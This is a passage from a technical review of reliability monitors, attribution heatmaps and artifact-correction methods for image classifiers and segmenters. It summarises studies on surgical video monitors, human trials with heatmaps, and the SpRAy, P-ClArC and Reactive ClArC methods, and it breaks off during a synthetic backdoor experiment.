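Adding context sensitivity to entropy gives a gain of about 0.055, much larger than the gain Maag and Riedlinger found over MetaSeg. But plain entropy is an easier baseline to beat than MetaSeg. The lead over three networks is only 0.019, and the confidence intervals in the individual settings are wide and overlap.

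### The surgical monitor

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Pham, Cao and Huynh, August 2026) presents a monitor for segmenters that outline instruments in surgical video. It uses 22 features that can be computed without access to the network's internals. Seven describe confidence, six the shape of the mask, five the mask's change over time, and four image quality, such as blur and brightness. Decision trees trained on frames with known masks combine the features into a risk score. Computing the features takes about half a millisecond per frame, whereas MiSuRe takes three to four seconds per image.

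Pham and colleagues trained and calibrated the monitor on seven videos and tested it on three others, with 825 frames in total. They also damaged the test frames with six kinds of corruption, such as noise, motion blur and compression, at five levels of severity. In the main test, the monitor was trained on five kinds of corruption and tested on the sixth. Its AUROC for detecting bad masks was 0.814, while entropy scored 0.481, slightly worse than guessing. Averaging entropy over the whole frame may explain part of this failure. If a segmenter misses an instrument completely, the frame contains no uncertain outline, so its average entropy can fall. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) cites a benchmark in which how pixel confidences were combined strongly affected failure detection.

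A monitor could also score well just by detecting that a frame is corrupted. To rule this out, Pham and colleagues compared good and bad masks among corrupted frames only, with an AUROC of 0.946. This figure still overstates how well the monitor separates good masks from bad ones, because it pools all levels of severity. Severe corruption causes more failures, so recognising severity raises the score. Within a single level of severity, the AUROC was between 0.807 and 0.861, still far better than entropy.

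The remaining results are less favourable:

- On undamaged frames, the monitor's AUROC for masks with an IoU below 0.5 was 0.877, against 0.764 for entropy. With only three test videos, its 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 0.99.
- At moderate corruption, a single threshold flagged 40.4% of the correct masks.
- That threshold missed 10% of failures overall but half of those at the mildest level. Separate thresholds for each level fixed this, at the price of flagging 58.7% of correct masks at the mildest level.
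- On SAM2, a general-purpose segmenter, entropy beat the transferred monitor by 0.988 to 0.930 for masks with an IoU below 0.75.

Pham and colleagues also trained a monitor on the confidence features alone, and the full feature set performed only modestly better on unseen corruptions. Most of the advantage over entropy therefore comes from combining several confidence measures. Attribution features would have to beat that learned combination, because beating raw entropy is fairly easy.

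### A test that would settle the question

No published study seems to compare attribution features directly with a strong confidence-based monitor for masks. Such a study would train the same kind of classifier on three sets of features: confidence and mask shape, attributions, and both together. As with CANARY, the key result is how much the combined monitor improves on the one that uses only confidence and mask shape. A fourth monitor should use the same computing time to measure disagreement between several networks. As a control, the researchers could repeat the experiment with attribution maps from a network with random weights, as in the randomization test.

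The test images should come from new patients and hospitals. Some should contain misleading context, because a confident mask can be wrong there and attributions have the best chance of helping. Objects that the segmenter misses entirely need separate treatment. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which tests entropy and disagreement between five networks, excludes them from its detection scores because they leave no predicted region to measure, and reports them as undetectable failures. An attribution target built from the predicted mask has the same limitation for these objects.

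*Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) is a good example of how to compare monitors statistically. It evaluates them on the same 1,223 images and uses DeLong's test, which accounts for the correlation between AUROCs computed on the same images. Even that many images might be too few. If 100 of the masks were bad, an AUROC of 0.88 would have a standard error of about 0.02, so an improvement of one percentage point, as in Maag and Riedlinger's experiment, could easily go undetected.

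## Whether people judge predictions better with attribution maps

A monitor reduces an attribution map to a number and compares it with a threshold, but in many deployments a person looks at the map instead. For example, the software draws a heatmap over a photograph of a patient's skin, and a dermatologist decides whether to believe the predicted label.

Researchers test whether heatmaps help people judge predictions by giving a task with a right answer to people with and without the maps. The results depend heavily on the task, which might be to accept or reject a prediction, guess which wrong label the model gave, predict the model's output for a new image, or decide whether a model with a hidden fault is fit for use.

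### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran the test closest to a reliability check. They showed 320 people an image, the label that a ResNet-34 network had given it and the softmax confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw one of these:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
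- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small share of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest score;
- a heatmap from a salient-object detector, a separate network that marks whatever stands out in a picture and has no access to the classifier;
- the three training images of the predicted class that were closest to the new image in the network's internal features.

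About half the participants judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the others judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each participant judged 30 images from a pool in which a third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary mistakes and a third were mistakes caused by an adversarial attack. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| Display, in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
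|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient-object heatmap | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The attribution maps made no significant difference on ImageNet, and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at judging dog labels. Since two thirds of the labels in the pool were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group that judged dog labels.

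A deployed classifier is right far more often than that, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the accuracy on natural images alone, weighting easy and hard images by how often they occur. The maps look better on this measure. Accepting every ImageNet label above the best confidence threshold, with no human involved, gave 80.8% correct decisions. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. But all three kinds of heatmap, including the one from the salient-object detector, put people roughly 6 to 8 points above the threshold, so at least some of the benefit did not come from showing what the classifier had used. On natural dog images, people with heatmaps did worse than the threshold's 81.1%, probably because most of them could not tell the breeds apart.

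Nguyen and colleagues propose that the maps helped so little because they often mark the main object whether or not the label is right. When the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the Grad-CAM map highlighted the bird. That map may be faithful, since the evidence for "lorikeet" was presumably on the bird, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the bird is a lorikeet.

A hypothetical example shows how little a reader can learn from such a map. Suppose maps fall on the main object for 90% of right predictions and 85% of wrong ones, and the model is right 80% of the time. A reader who sees the map fall on the object should raise her estimate that the label is right from 80% to 81%. If the map misses the object, she should lower it to 73%, which is still not low enough to reject the label. The map would be more useful if it differed more between right and wrong predictions, but the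 way it is computed doesn't ensure that.

This would also explain why maps that locate the object well were hardly more useful. On ImageNet, the overlap between a Grad-CAM map and the annotators' box around the object correlated at only 0.22 with people's accuracy. The correlations for Extremal Perturbation and for dogs were close to zero.

### Guessing the wrong label

People who know that a prediction is wrong may also want to know what went wrong. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers a misclassified ImageNet photograph with its correct label and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. The other four options were random ImageNet classes. For half of the answers, the workers also saw five heatmaps: three from Extremal Perturbation at different sizes, one from Grad-CAM and one from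 SmoothGrad.

The heatmaps made the workers' guesses less accurate. In the first experiment, accuracy was 73% with heatmaps and 81% without, but most workers took part in both conditions and the two conditions used different images. The second experiment used the same 200 images for both conditions, and each worker took part in only one. Accuracy was again lower with heatmaps, at 63% compared with 73% without.

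Shen and Huang sorted the errors by their likely cause. When the classifier confused similar-looking objects, workers' accuracy fell from 84% to 66% with maps in the second experiment. This task is easy without a map, because the worker only has to pick the option that most resembles the object. When the classifier relied on the surroundings, for example by predicting "shower curtain" for a bathroom that had none, accuracy fell from 59% to 41%. This drop is more surprising, since a map that highlights the bathroom should be a good clue. There were only 18 such images, but the first experiment showed a similar drop.

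The five maps may have confused people simply because there were so many. A control group with five irrelevant heatmaps would have shown how much of the drop came from the number of maps alone. Even so, these results don't support showing users several maps and leaving them to work out the error.

### Learning how a model behaves

Maps did better when people used them to learn a rule. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had participants study five images with the model's predictions, then predict its output for seven new images, and repeat this twice with further images. Some participants saw maps while studying, but nobody saw maps during the tests. A participant could therefore only do well by working out what the model responds to. The experiment had three versions with about 240 participants each:

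- a classifier of huskies and wolves that relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal;
- a classifier of two plant families whose leaves can't be told apart by their outline;
- an ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

For the dogs and the foxes, the model misclassified half of the examples, so recognizing the animals did not help people predict its outputs. The table gives the percentage of the model's outputs that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests. The unrelated heatmap marks conspicuous parts of the image without using the model.

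| Display while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated heatmap | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradients | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points for huskies and wolves, by far the largest benefit in any of these experiments. The unrelated heatmap did not help, so the gain came from information about the model. No method made a significant difference for foxes.

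Colin and colleagues think this happens because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights the snow behind an animal, the reader can immediately form a rule to apply to the next picture. But if it highlights a fox's ear, she still doesn't know whether the model responds to the ear's length, shape or colour. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the regions highlighted for the two classes looked alike. They compared only three datasets, which differ in many other ways, but the explanation also fits Nguyen and colleagues' results with dog breeds.

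More faithful maps were not more useful to people. In the two versions where maps helped, some of the methods that did best in the deletion test helped least. A faithful map can be too scattered for a person to understand, whereas a coarse Grad-CAM blob over the snow is easy to read.

The husky result is a reason for operators to study maps before deployment. An operator who looks through a few dozen maps might discover that a skin-lesion classifier responds to coloured patches, and she would then recognise a risky picture without its map. But she would first have to notice the patches and recognise them as a problem.

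### Spurious features that nobody has pointed out

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people notice when a classifier relies on a spurious feature. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to every training image of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the feature to images of other classes moved more than 85% of them into the affected class, and as sound if it moved less than 10%.

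Then they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible spurious features. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three explanations: SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, or the training images with the largest estimated influence. TCAV uses concept activation vectors to measure how much a class depends on each concept in a list. The table gives the median ratings.

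| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model, and that with a warning, only TCAV did. This is a strict standard, since people with SmoothGrad maps did rate the faulty model one step below the sound one, whether or not they were warned, while people who saw only predictions did not rate it lower. The maps may have raised some doubt, but a median rating of 3 means that the typical participant was undecided about a model that should not have been used.

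TCAV has an advantage here because someone must list the spurious feature as a concept before TCAV can score it. A heatmap needs no list, but it reveals a tag only if the reader looks at an image that has one. It also can't clearly show a feature like background blur, which has no definite location. Adebayo and colleagues found that all the attribution methods they tested were poor at revealing blur, even when the feature to look for was known.

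The maps also produced false alarms, highlighting the tag even when the model ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. For hand X-rays, plain gradients scored 0.65 when the model relied on the tag and 0.56 when it didn't. For dogs, they scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. So a reader who sees a highlighted tag can't be sure that it affected the prediction, but she could check by covering the tag and running the model again.

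### Clinicians and wrong advice

Clinicians know what evidence should count, so they might be better than online workers at noticing when a prediction relies on the wrong evidence. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial published in *JAMA* in December 2023. They gave hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that two cases came without a prediction, to measure how well the clinicians did unaided. In three others, the researchers used a deliberately biased model.

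The clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments without help from a model, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. The ordinary model improved their accuracy, and Healthcare Dive reports that adding explanations improved it further. The biased model lowered their accuracy, and explanations did not significantly reduce the drop. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey.

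Explanations can raise people's average accuracy in judging predictions while making them miss more of the model's errors. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and clinicians accept 85% of its right predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. On average, they judge 81.5 predictions correctly and accept 5 wrong ones. If explanations only make them more trusting, so that they accept 95% of the right predictions and 70% of the wrong ones, they judge 88.5 correctly but accept 7 wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that people accepted more labels when shown attribution maps or nearest images. Accepting wrong advice in this way is called over-reliance or automation bias, and a reliability check should prevent it. Trials therefore need to report results for right and wrong predictions separately.

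*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, nearly half of them from 2025. About two thirds (33) had ten or fewer participants. Only six directly tested whether explanations affect how often clinicians accept wrong predictions. Of those six, two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

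The larger trials of heatmaps that Ud Din and colleagues describe are mostly discouraging:

- Jin and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well. The last step was not significant, and 31% of the changes that the maps prompted were wrong.
- Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast-cancer predictions, including maps of the tumour's location. Accuracy was lower with the extra detail than with the plain prediction.
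- Carlile and colleagues (2020) put a model with Grad-CAM heatmaps into routine use in an emergency department, where 45 physicians used it to read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The physicians did not change their diagnoses.
- Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions on mammograms from 92 radiologists. Heatmaps did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions.

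The mammogram trial used explanations that the researchers designed by hand, so noisy attribution methods can't explain the result. More faithful maps might not have helped.

Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that clinicians at three centres graded narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound significantly better when they used a model with Grad-CAM maps. Ud Din and colleagues count 23 positive results among the 34 studies that measured diagnostic decisions. But that count includes the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, nearly all of which came from the model's prediction. Comparing clinicians who have no model with clinicians who have both a model and maps can't show whether the maps helped. The 2025 trials add one harmful result and one promising one, but they don't overturn the earlier finding that heatmaps rarely help people catch a model's mistakes.

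### Confidence in a map is a poor guide

Clinicians tend to like heatmaps even when the heatmaps don't improve their decisions. Of the 33 studies in the review that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026), 24 people rated explanations from 20 methods and generally preferred heatmaps to explanations made of concepts. Yet in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, only the concept scores led people to reject a faulty model. Ratings like those in the benchmark measure how convincing an explanation seems, but an explanation of a wrong prediction shouldn't be convincing.

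People are also poor judges of their own understanding. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 377 participants who studied internal features of six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw example images with heatmaps, then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image, or described it in words and rated their confidence. The features of DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose model, received the highest confidence ratings but the lowest click score, 71 on a scale where guessing gives 50. A conventionally trained network of similar size scored 86. The other three general-purpose models also scored below that network, so explanations of such models may be harder to read than those in the experiments with older classifiers.

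### Showing similar cases instead

In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, participants did best on ImageNet when they saw the nearest training images. These images also raised accuracy on natural dog photographs to 82.9%, slightly above that of the confidence threshold. Unlike a heatmap, they let people compare the input with other images. Someone who sees three lorikeets beside a bee-eater, for example, can notice that the colours don't match. All participants had already seen three random images of the predicted class before each question, so the advantage came from choosing close matches. The pattern was the same among eleven machine-learning researchers. The six who saw nearest images were correct 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps.

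Close matches can also mislead people. On adversarial dog photographs, the nearest images often showed a breed almost identical to the real one, and people accepted more wrong labels than when they saw only the model's confidence. This is why the nearest images did so badly with dogs in the mixed test.

There is less evidence from clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study by Cabitza and colleagues (2024) in which the accuracy of 16 clinicians rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases. In 2025 Cabitza's group showed ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which also improved their accuracy. These are the two studies that reported less over-reliance, and both used displays designed to make clinicians weigh alternatives. But Gallée and colleagues (2024) found that typical examples and concept scores made six clinicians more confident in wrong predictions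 as well as right ones.

A malignant lesion beside a coloured patch would be a difficult case for a display of nearest neighbours, because its neighbours among the benign training images would probably have patches too. A dermatologist shown three of them might realise that the model had responded to the patches, or she might see three harmless lesions that look much like her patient's and feel reassured. A heatmap highlighting the patch would be a more direct warning, provided she knew that patches are irrelevant. Nguyen and colleagues suggest trying both displays together, which seems sensible for this case.

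## Removing a known spurious feature at prediction time

A dermatologist who sees a heatmap highlight a coloured patch can disregard the model's label, but then she has to judge the lesion without the model's help. An operator who already knows that the model relies on patches could instead cancel their influence inside the network and keep the rest of the prediction. The operator has to find the images that the model classifies based on the artifact, work out how the artifact changes the network's activations, and undo that change in each new image, but doesn't have to retrain the network.

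*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) combined these steps. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

### Finding the images that an artifact decides

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts attribution maps into groups. If a model recognises most garbage trucks by their shape but some by a watermark in the corner, the maps for the watermarked pictures should resemble one another and differ from the rest. The procedure has five steps:

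1. Compute an LRP map $h_i$ for every training image of one class.
2. Link each map to its most similar maps, with a weight such as $s_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, and set all other weights to zero.
3. Form the matrix $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ holds the weights and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds their row sums. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each map a short list of coordinates, and closely linked maps get similar coordinates.
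4. Run an ordinary clustering method on these coordinates.
5. Show a person the images and maps in each cluster, so that she can decide whether the shared feature is a valid reason for the label.

To avoid doing the last step for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Anders and colleagues ranked the classes by how cleanly their clusters separate. "Laptop" came first because of a large cluster of nearly identical pictures of one laptop lid. But a clean separation doesn't prove that there is an artifact. In the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters showed ordinary swimming trunks, and only the third showed the spurious feature, men's upper bodies.

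SpRAy can also miss artifacts. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits. In each network's training set, a fifth of the images of one digit had a distinctive colour. The coloured images formed a clear cluster for six of the networks. The network trained with coloured eights often misclassified other coloured digits as eights, but SpRAy did not reveal this. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that SpRAy also performs poorly with complex features and very small groups of images.

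Simpler methods that look for unusual activations may fail to find images with a spurious feature. Anders and colleagues added a small grey square to a quarter of the airplane photographs in CIFAR-10 and tried to find these pictures by their activations, but the AUROC was barely above 0.5. When they put the square on pictures of other things and labelled those "airplane", the same method found them perfectly. The activations of the marked airplanes don't stand out because the pictures still show airplanes. They didn't run SpRAy on these photographs, so it might have failed too.

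### Subtracting the artifact

Once the operator has a set of images with the artifact and a set without it, she can compute a concept activation vector $v$, which points from the activations of the clean images towards those of the images with the artifact. Both sets should come from the same class. Otherwise $v$ also includes the difference between the classes.

Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), the correction method of Anders and colleagues, scales $v$ to length 1 and inserts one operation after the chosen layer:

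$$h(a) = a - v\,v^\top (a - z).$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector of the new image and $z$ is the mean activation of clean images. The product $v^\top(a - z)$ measures how far $a$ lies from $z$ along $v$. P-ClArC moves $a$ back along $v$ by that distance and leaves the components orthogonal to $v$ unchanged. The remaining layers then compute the prediction as usual.

If the rest of the network is linear, with a logit of $w^\top a + b$, the correction lowers the logit by $(w^\top v)\,(v^\top(a - z))$. This is the attribution of the direction $v$ with $z$ as the baseline, so P-ClArC is equivalent to subtracting the marker's 2.0 in the two-feature model. In a deep network, the later layers process the corrected activations, so the correction doesn't depend on a linear estimate of their response.

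In this example, a layer has two activations. The first is higher when the lesion looks benign, and the second is higher when there is a patch. Clean images average $z = (1, 1)$, and the logit for "benign" is $a_1 + 2a_2 - 4$. The table shows a clean benign lesion and a malignant lesion beside a patch, corrected with two different vectors.

| Image | Uncorrected | Corrected with $v = (0, 1)$ | Corrected with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ |
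|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | (3, 1), logit 1 | (3, 1), logit 1 | (2.28, 0.04), logit −1.64 |
| Malignant, with patch | (0, 5), logit 6 | (0, 1), logit −2 | (−1.56, 2.92), logit 0.28 |

With the vector (0, 1), the correction leaves the clean image unchanged and gives the malignant lesion the right label. With (0.6, 0.8), both predictions are wrong. For the clean image, $a - z$ is (2, 0), so the distance along $v$ is 1.2 and the correction subtracts 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.72, 0.96). The lesion in the clean image looks more benign than average, and the projection removes some of that valid evidence as if it came from a patch.

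Projecting out the second vector also leaves much of the patch's effect in place. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $v$ and the artifact's true effect, a fraction $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ of that effect remains. In the example $c$ is 0.8, so 60% remains.

### Two ways to compute the vector

The usual method is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of images and use its weights as $v$. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a pattern-based vector instead:

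$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)},$$

where $t$ records whether an image has the artifact. With only two possible values of $t$, this vector points along the difference between the mean activations of the two sets.

The two methods can disagree even with unlimited data. Suppose patches raise the second activation and don't affect the first, so the pattern-based vector is (0, 1). Within each set, suppose both activations have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.75, perhaps because bright light raises one and lowers the other. For normally distributed data, the best linear classifier then has weights proportional to (0.75, 1), or (0.6, 0.8) at length 1. When the second activation is high by chance, the first tends to be low, so adding 0.75 times the first to the second cancels much of the random variation and reduces the variance from 1 to 0.44. This makes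 the classifier better at detecting patches, but its weights no longer show what a patch changes.

Classifier weights also depend on the scale of the activations. If one activation takes values a thousand times as large as another, the classifier needs only a tiny weight for it, so the weight vector has a small component along that activation even when the activation encodes the artifact.

A wrong vector can also mislead an operator who wants to know whether the model uses the artifact. TCAV tests this by checking whether the logit rises along $v$. Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional example in which the model was insensitive to an artifact. The pattern-based vector correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, but the classifier-based vector gave a sensitivity that depended on unrelated noise.

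In real networks, researchers can add an artifact to an image, record how the activations change, and compare this change with $v$. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reactive Model Correction* with ISIC2019, a skin-lesion collection of 25,331 images in eight classes. The table gives average cosines for two of their artifacts, band-aids and bright reflections. They computed some vectors from the same images with and without a pasted artifact, and others from images that already had one.

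| Network | Artifact | Pattern, pasted | Classifier, pasted | Pattern, natural | Classifier, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Reflection | 0.617 | 0.343 | 0.469 | 0.328 |
| ResNet18 | Band-aid | 0.406 | 0.215 | 0.166 | 0.156 |
| VGG16 | Reflection | 0.919 | 0.180 | 0.885 | 0.430 |
| VGG16 | Band-aid | 0.588 | 0.132 | 0.482 | 0.235 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Reflection | 0.655 | 0.093 | 0.332 | 0.424 |
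| EfficientNet-B0 | Band-aid | 0.454 | 0.054 | −0.077 | 0.080 |

Pattern-based vectors are much better when they come from pasted artifacts, though the comparison favours those vectors because the test images have pasted artifacts too. With natural artifacts, the advantage is smaller and disappears on EfficientNet-B0.

Most of these cosines are low for a method that relies on one direction. With a cosine of 0.406, the projection would leave 91% of the band-aid's effect on the activations. Some of what remains may not matter to the later layers, but an operator shouldn't assume that the projection has removed the band-aid's influence.

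### Early tests of P-ClArC

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on VGG16 networks for everyday photographs, skin lesions and faces. Many artifacts are hard to paste into a picture convincingly, so they added $v$ to the activations instead and checked whether P-ClArC restored the predictions. In one layer of the skin-lesion network, adding the band-aid vector lowered the average probability of the true class from 0.97 to 0.30, and P-ClArC raised it back to 0.96.

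This part of the test is easy to pass. For any number $c$,

$$h(a + cv) = a + cv - v\,v^\top(a - z) - cv = h(a),$$

so the projection removes whatever multiple of $v$ the researchers have just added, even if $v$ has nothing to do with band-aids. At the input layer, where the vector did not represent band-aids meaningfully, P-ClArC still raised the probability of the true class from 0.38 to 0.83.

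Anders and colleagues recognised this problem and added a better check. They applied LRP to the linear classifier that defined $v$ to see which parts of an image the vector responds to. In the skin-lesion network, the maps for a late layer marked the band-aids precisely, but those for an earlier layer partly marked the mole. The best layer depended on the artifact. Simple artifacts that always appear in the same place, such as the laptop lid, were easiest to remove in an earlier layer, while the heads of shop mannequins required a later one.

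The correction can work poorly when the vector represents several things at once, as it did for the faces. The network predicted whether a person was male or female with 94% accuracy, partly from shirt collars, which few women in the data wore. Anders and colleagues computed the collar vector from pictures of men, and it also responded to uncovered ears. For women with collars, the correction did not reliably reduce the collar's influence. Overall accuracy fell because the correction made more right predictions wrong than wrong predictions right.

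P-ClArC leaves clean images unchanged only if they don't vary along $v$. Bareeva and colleagues found considerable variation among 500 clean images from ISIC2019. In ResNet18, images with pale skin or white patches lay far along the reflection vector, and such features may matter for the diagnosis. The same feature can also be spurious for one class and valid for another. If a network has learned to recognise horses by the striped hurdles they jump over, suppressing stripes could make it confuse zebras with horses.

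### Correcting only when a condition holds

Reactive ClArC, the method that Bareeva and colleagues propose, applies the projection only to images that meet a condition. The network first makes an ordinary prediction. A rule then decides which artifacts to remove, if any, and the layers after the projection run a second time. Bareeva and colleagues list five possible conditions:

| Condition | The method corrects the image when |
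|---|---|
| Predicted class | the model predicts a class associated with the artifact |
| Artifact presence | a detector finds the artifact in the image |
| Artifact relevance | an attribution score shows that the artifact contributed to the prediction |
| Prediction strategy | the prediction belongs to a group that someone has marked as invalid, such as a PCX prototype |
| Expert decision | a person requests it after looking at the explanations |

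The only conditions tested for applying the correction were the predicted class, the presence of an artifact, and a combination of both. None of these requires an attribution score for the new image. Attributions helped to find the artifacts beforehand and to evaluate the correction afterwards. The relevance condition would use attributions more, because it could skip the correction when a patch is present but the model has based its prediction on the lesion.

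For the class condition, the researchers specified which artifacts to remove for each predicted label. They removed the directions for band-aids and skin markings when the network predicted an ordinary mole, and those for skin markings and reflections when it predicted benign keratosis, a harmless growth. This condition doesn't check whether the image contains the artifact. For the artifact condition, they trained linear classifiers on the activations to detect artifacts, and these classifiers were right for 92% to 100% of held-out skin images. Reactive ClArC therefore uses a classifier to detect the artifact and a pattern-based vector to remove it, because each is suited to that task.

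### Results on skin lesions

Bareeva and colleagues tested three networks on clean images and on images to which they had added a reflection. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Correction | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, reflection | VGG16, clean | VGG16, reflection | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 50.1 | 79.5 | 20.1 | 85.3 | 57.9 |
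| P-ClArC | 61.0 | 45.1 | 63.8 | 56.8 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| Reactive, class | 83.3 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 47.7 | 78.6 | 65.7 |
| Reactive, artifact | 83.0 | 46.2 | 79.2 | 27.6 | 83.5 | 59.8 |
| Reactive, both | 83.0 | 50.3 | 79.2 | 27.4 | 84.4 | 63.0 |

P-ClArC lost between 16 and 34 points on clean images, and requiring both conditions reduced the loss to less than one point. Most of this improvement comes from not applying the projection to clean images. If the projection lowers ResNet18's score on clean images by 22 points, and the detector wrongly triggers it for one clean image in twenty, the expected loss is about one point.

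On images with a reflection, the class condition raised accuracy for all three networks. But accuracy can be misleading here because about half of the images show ordinary moles. On clean images, EfficientNet-B0 with P-ClArC had an accuracy of 51.5% but an $F_1$ score of 8.5%. A model that labels every image "mole" and is right 51.5% of the time has an $F_1$ of 68% for moles and zero for the other seven classes, which averages to 8.5%. P-ClArC therefore seems to have made the network give every clean image the same label.

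The $F_1$ scores on images with a reflection are less encouraging than the accuracies. With the class condition, $F_1$ rose from 17.7% to 32.1% for VGG16 and from 50.2% to 52.4% for ResNet18, but fell from 57.1% to 53.0% for EfficientNet-B0. Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the models predicting common classes more often. On VGG16, the class condition has a higher $F_1$ than P-ClArC (32.1% compared with 24.3%) but a lower accuracy.

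The artifact condition helped VGG16 surprisingly little, given that all of these images had a reflection. Bareeva and colleagues explain that the conditions are not always accurate, so the correction is sometimes not applied. The detectors were trained on natural reflections and may have missed some of the pasted ones.

Even when the correction always runs, some of the reflection's influence remains. P-ClArC lowered the reflection's share of the LRP relevance from 46% to 21% on VGG16, but only from 24% to 19% on ResNet18 and from 22% to 19% on EfficientNet-B0. VGG16 also had the most accurate reflection vector, with a cosine of 0.919, which suggests that more accurate vectors would remove more of the influence.

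Every form of correction also lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on images with natural artifacts, from 83.9% to between 58.9% and 60.7%. Some loss is expected, because the artifact usually indicates the correct answer in this dataset and the uncorrected model benefits from it. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/56, so there were probably only 56 such images. If so, the rise from 80.4% to 82.1% on ResNet18 would be a net gain of one correct prediction.

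### Results on synthetic birds

FunnyBirds generates pictures of cartoon-like birds, so researchers can add an artifact exactly where they want it. For a backdoor test, Bareeva and colleagues put a green box into a third of the training pictures of species A and relabeled those pictures as species B, so the networks learned to predict B whenever a picture contained the box. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

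| Correction | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, box | VGG16, clean | VGG16, box | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 12.1 | 98.8 | 27.3 | 99.4 | 6.1 |
| P-ClArC | 40.1 | 100.0 | 59.9 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 3.0 |
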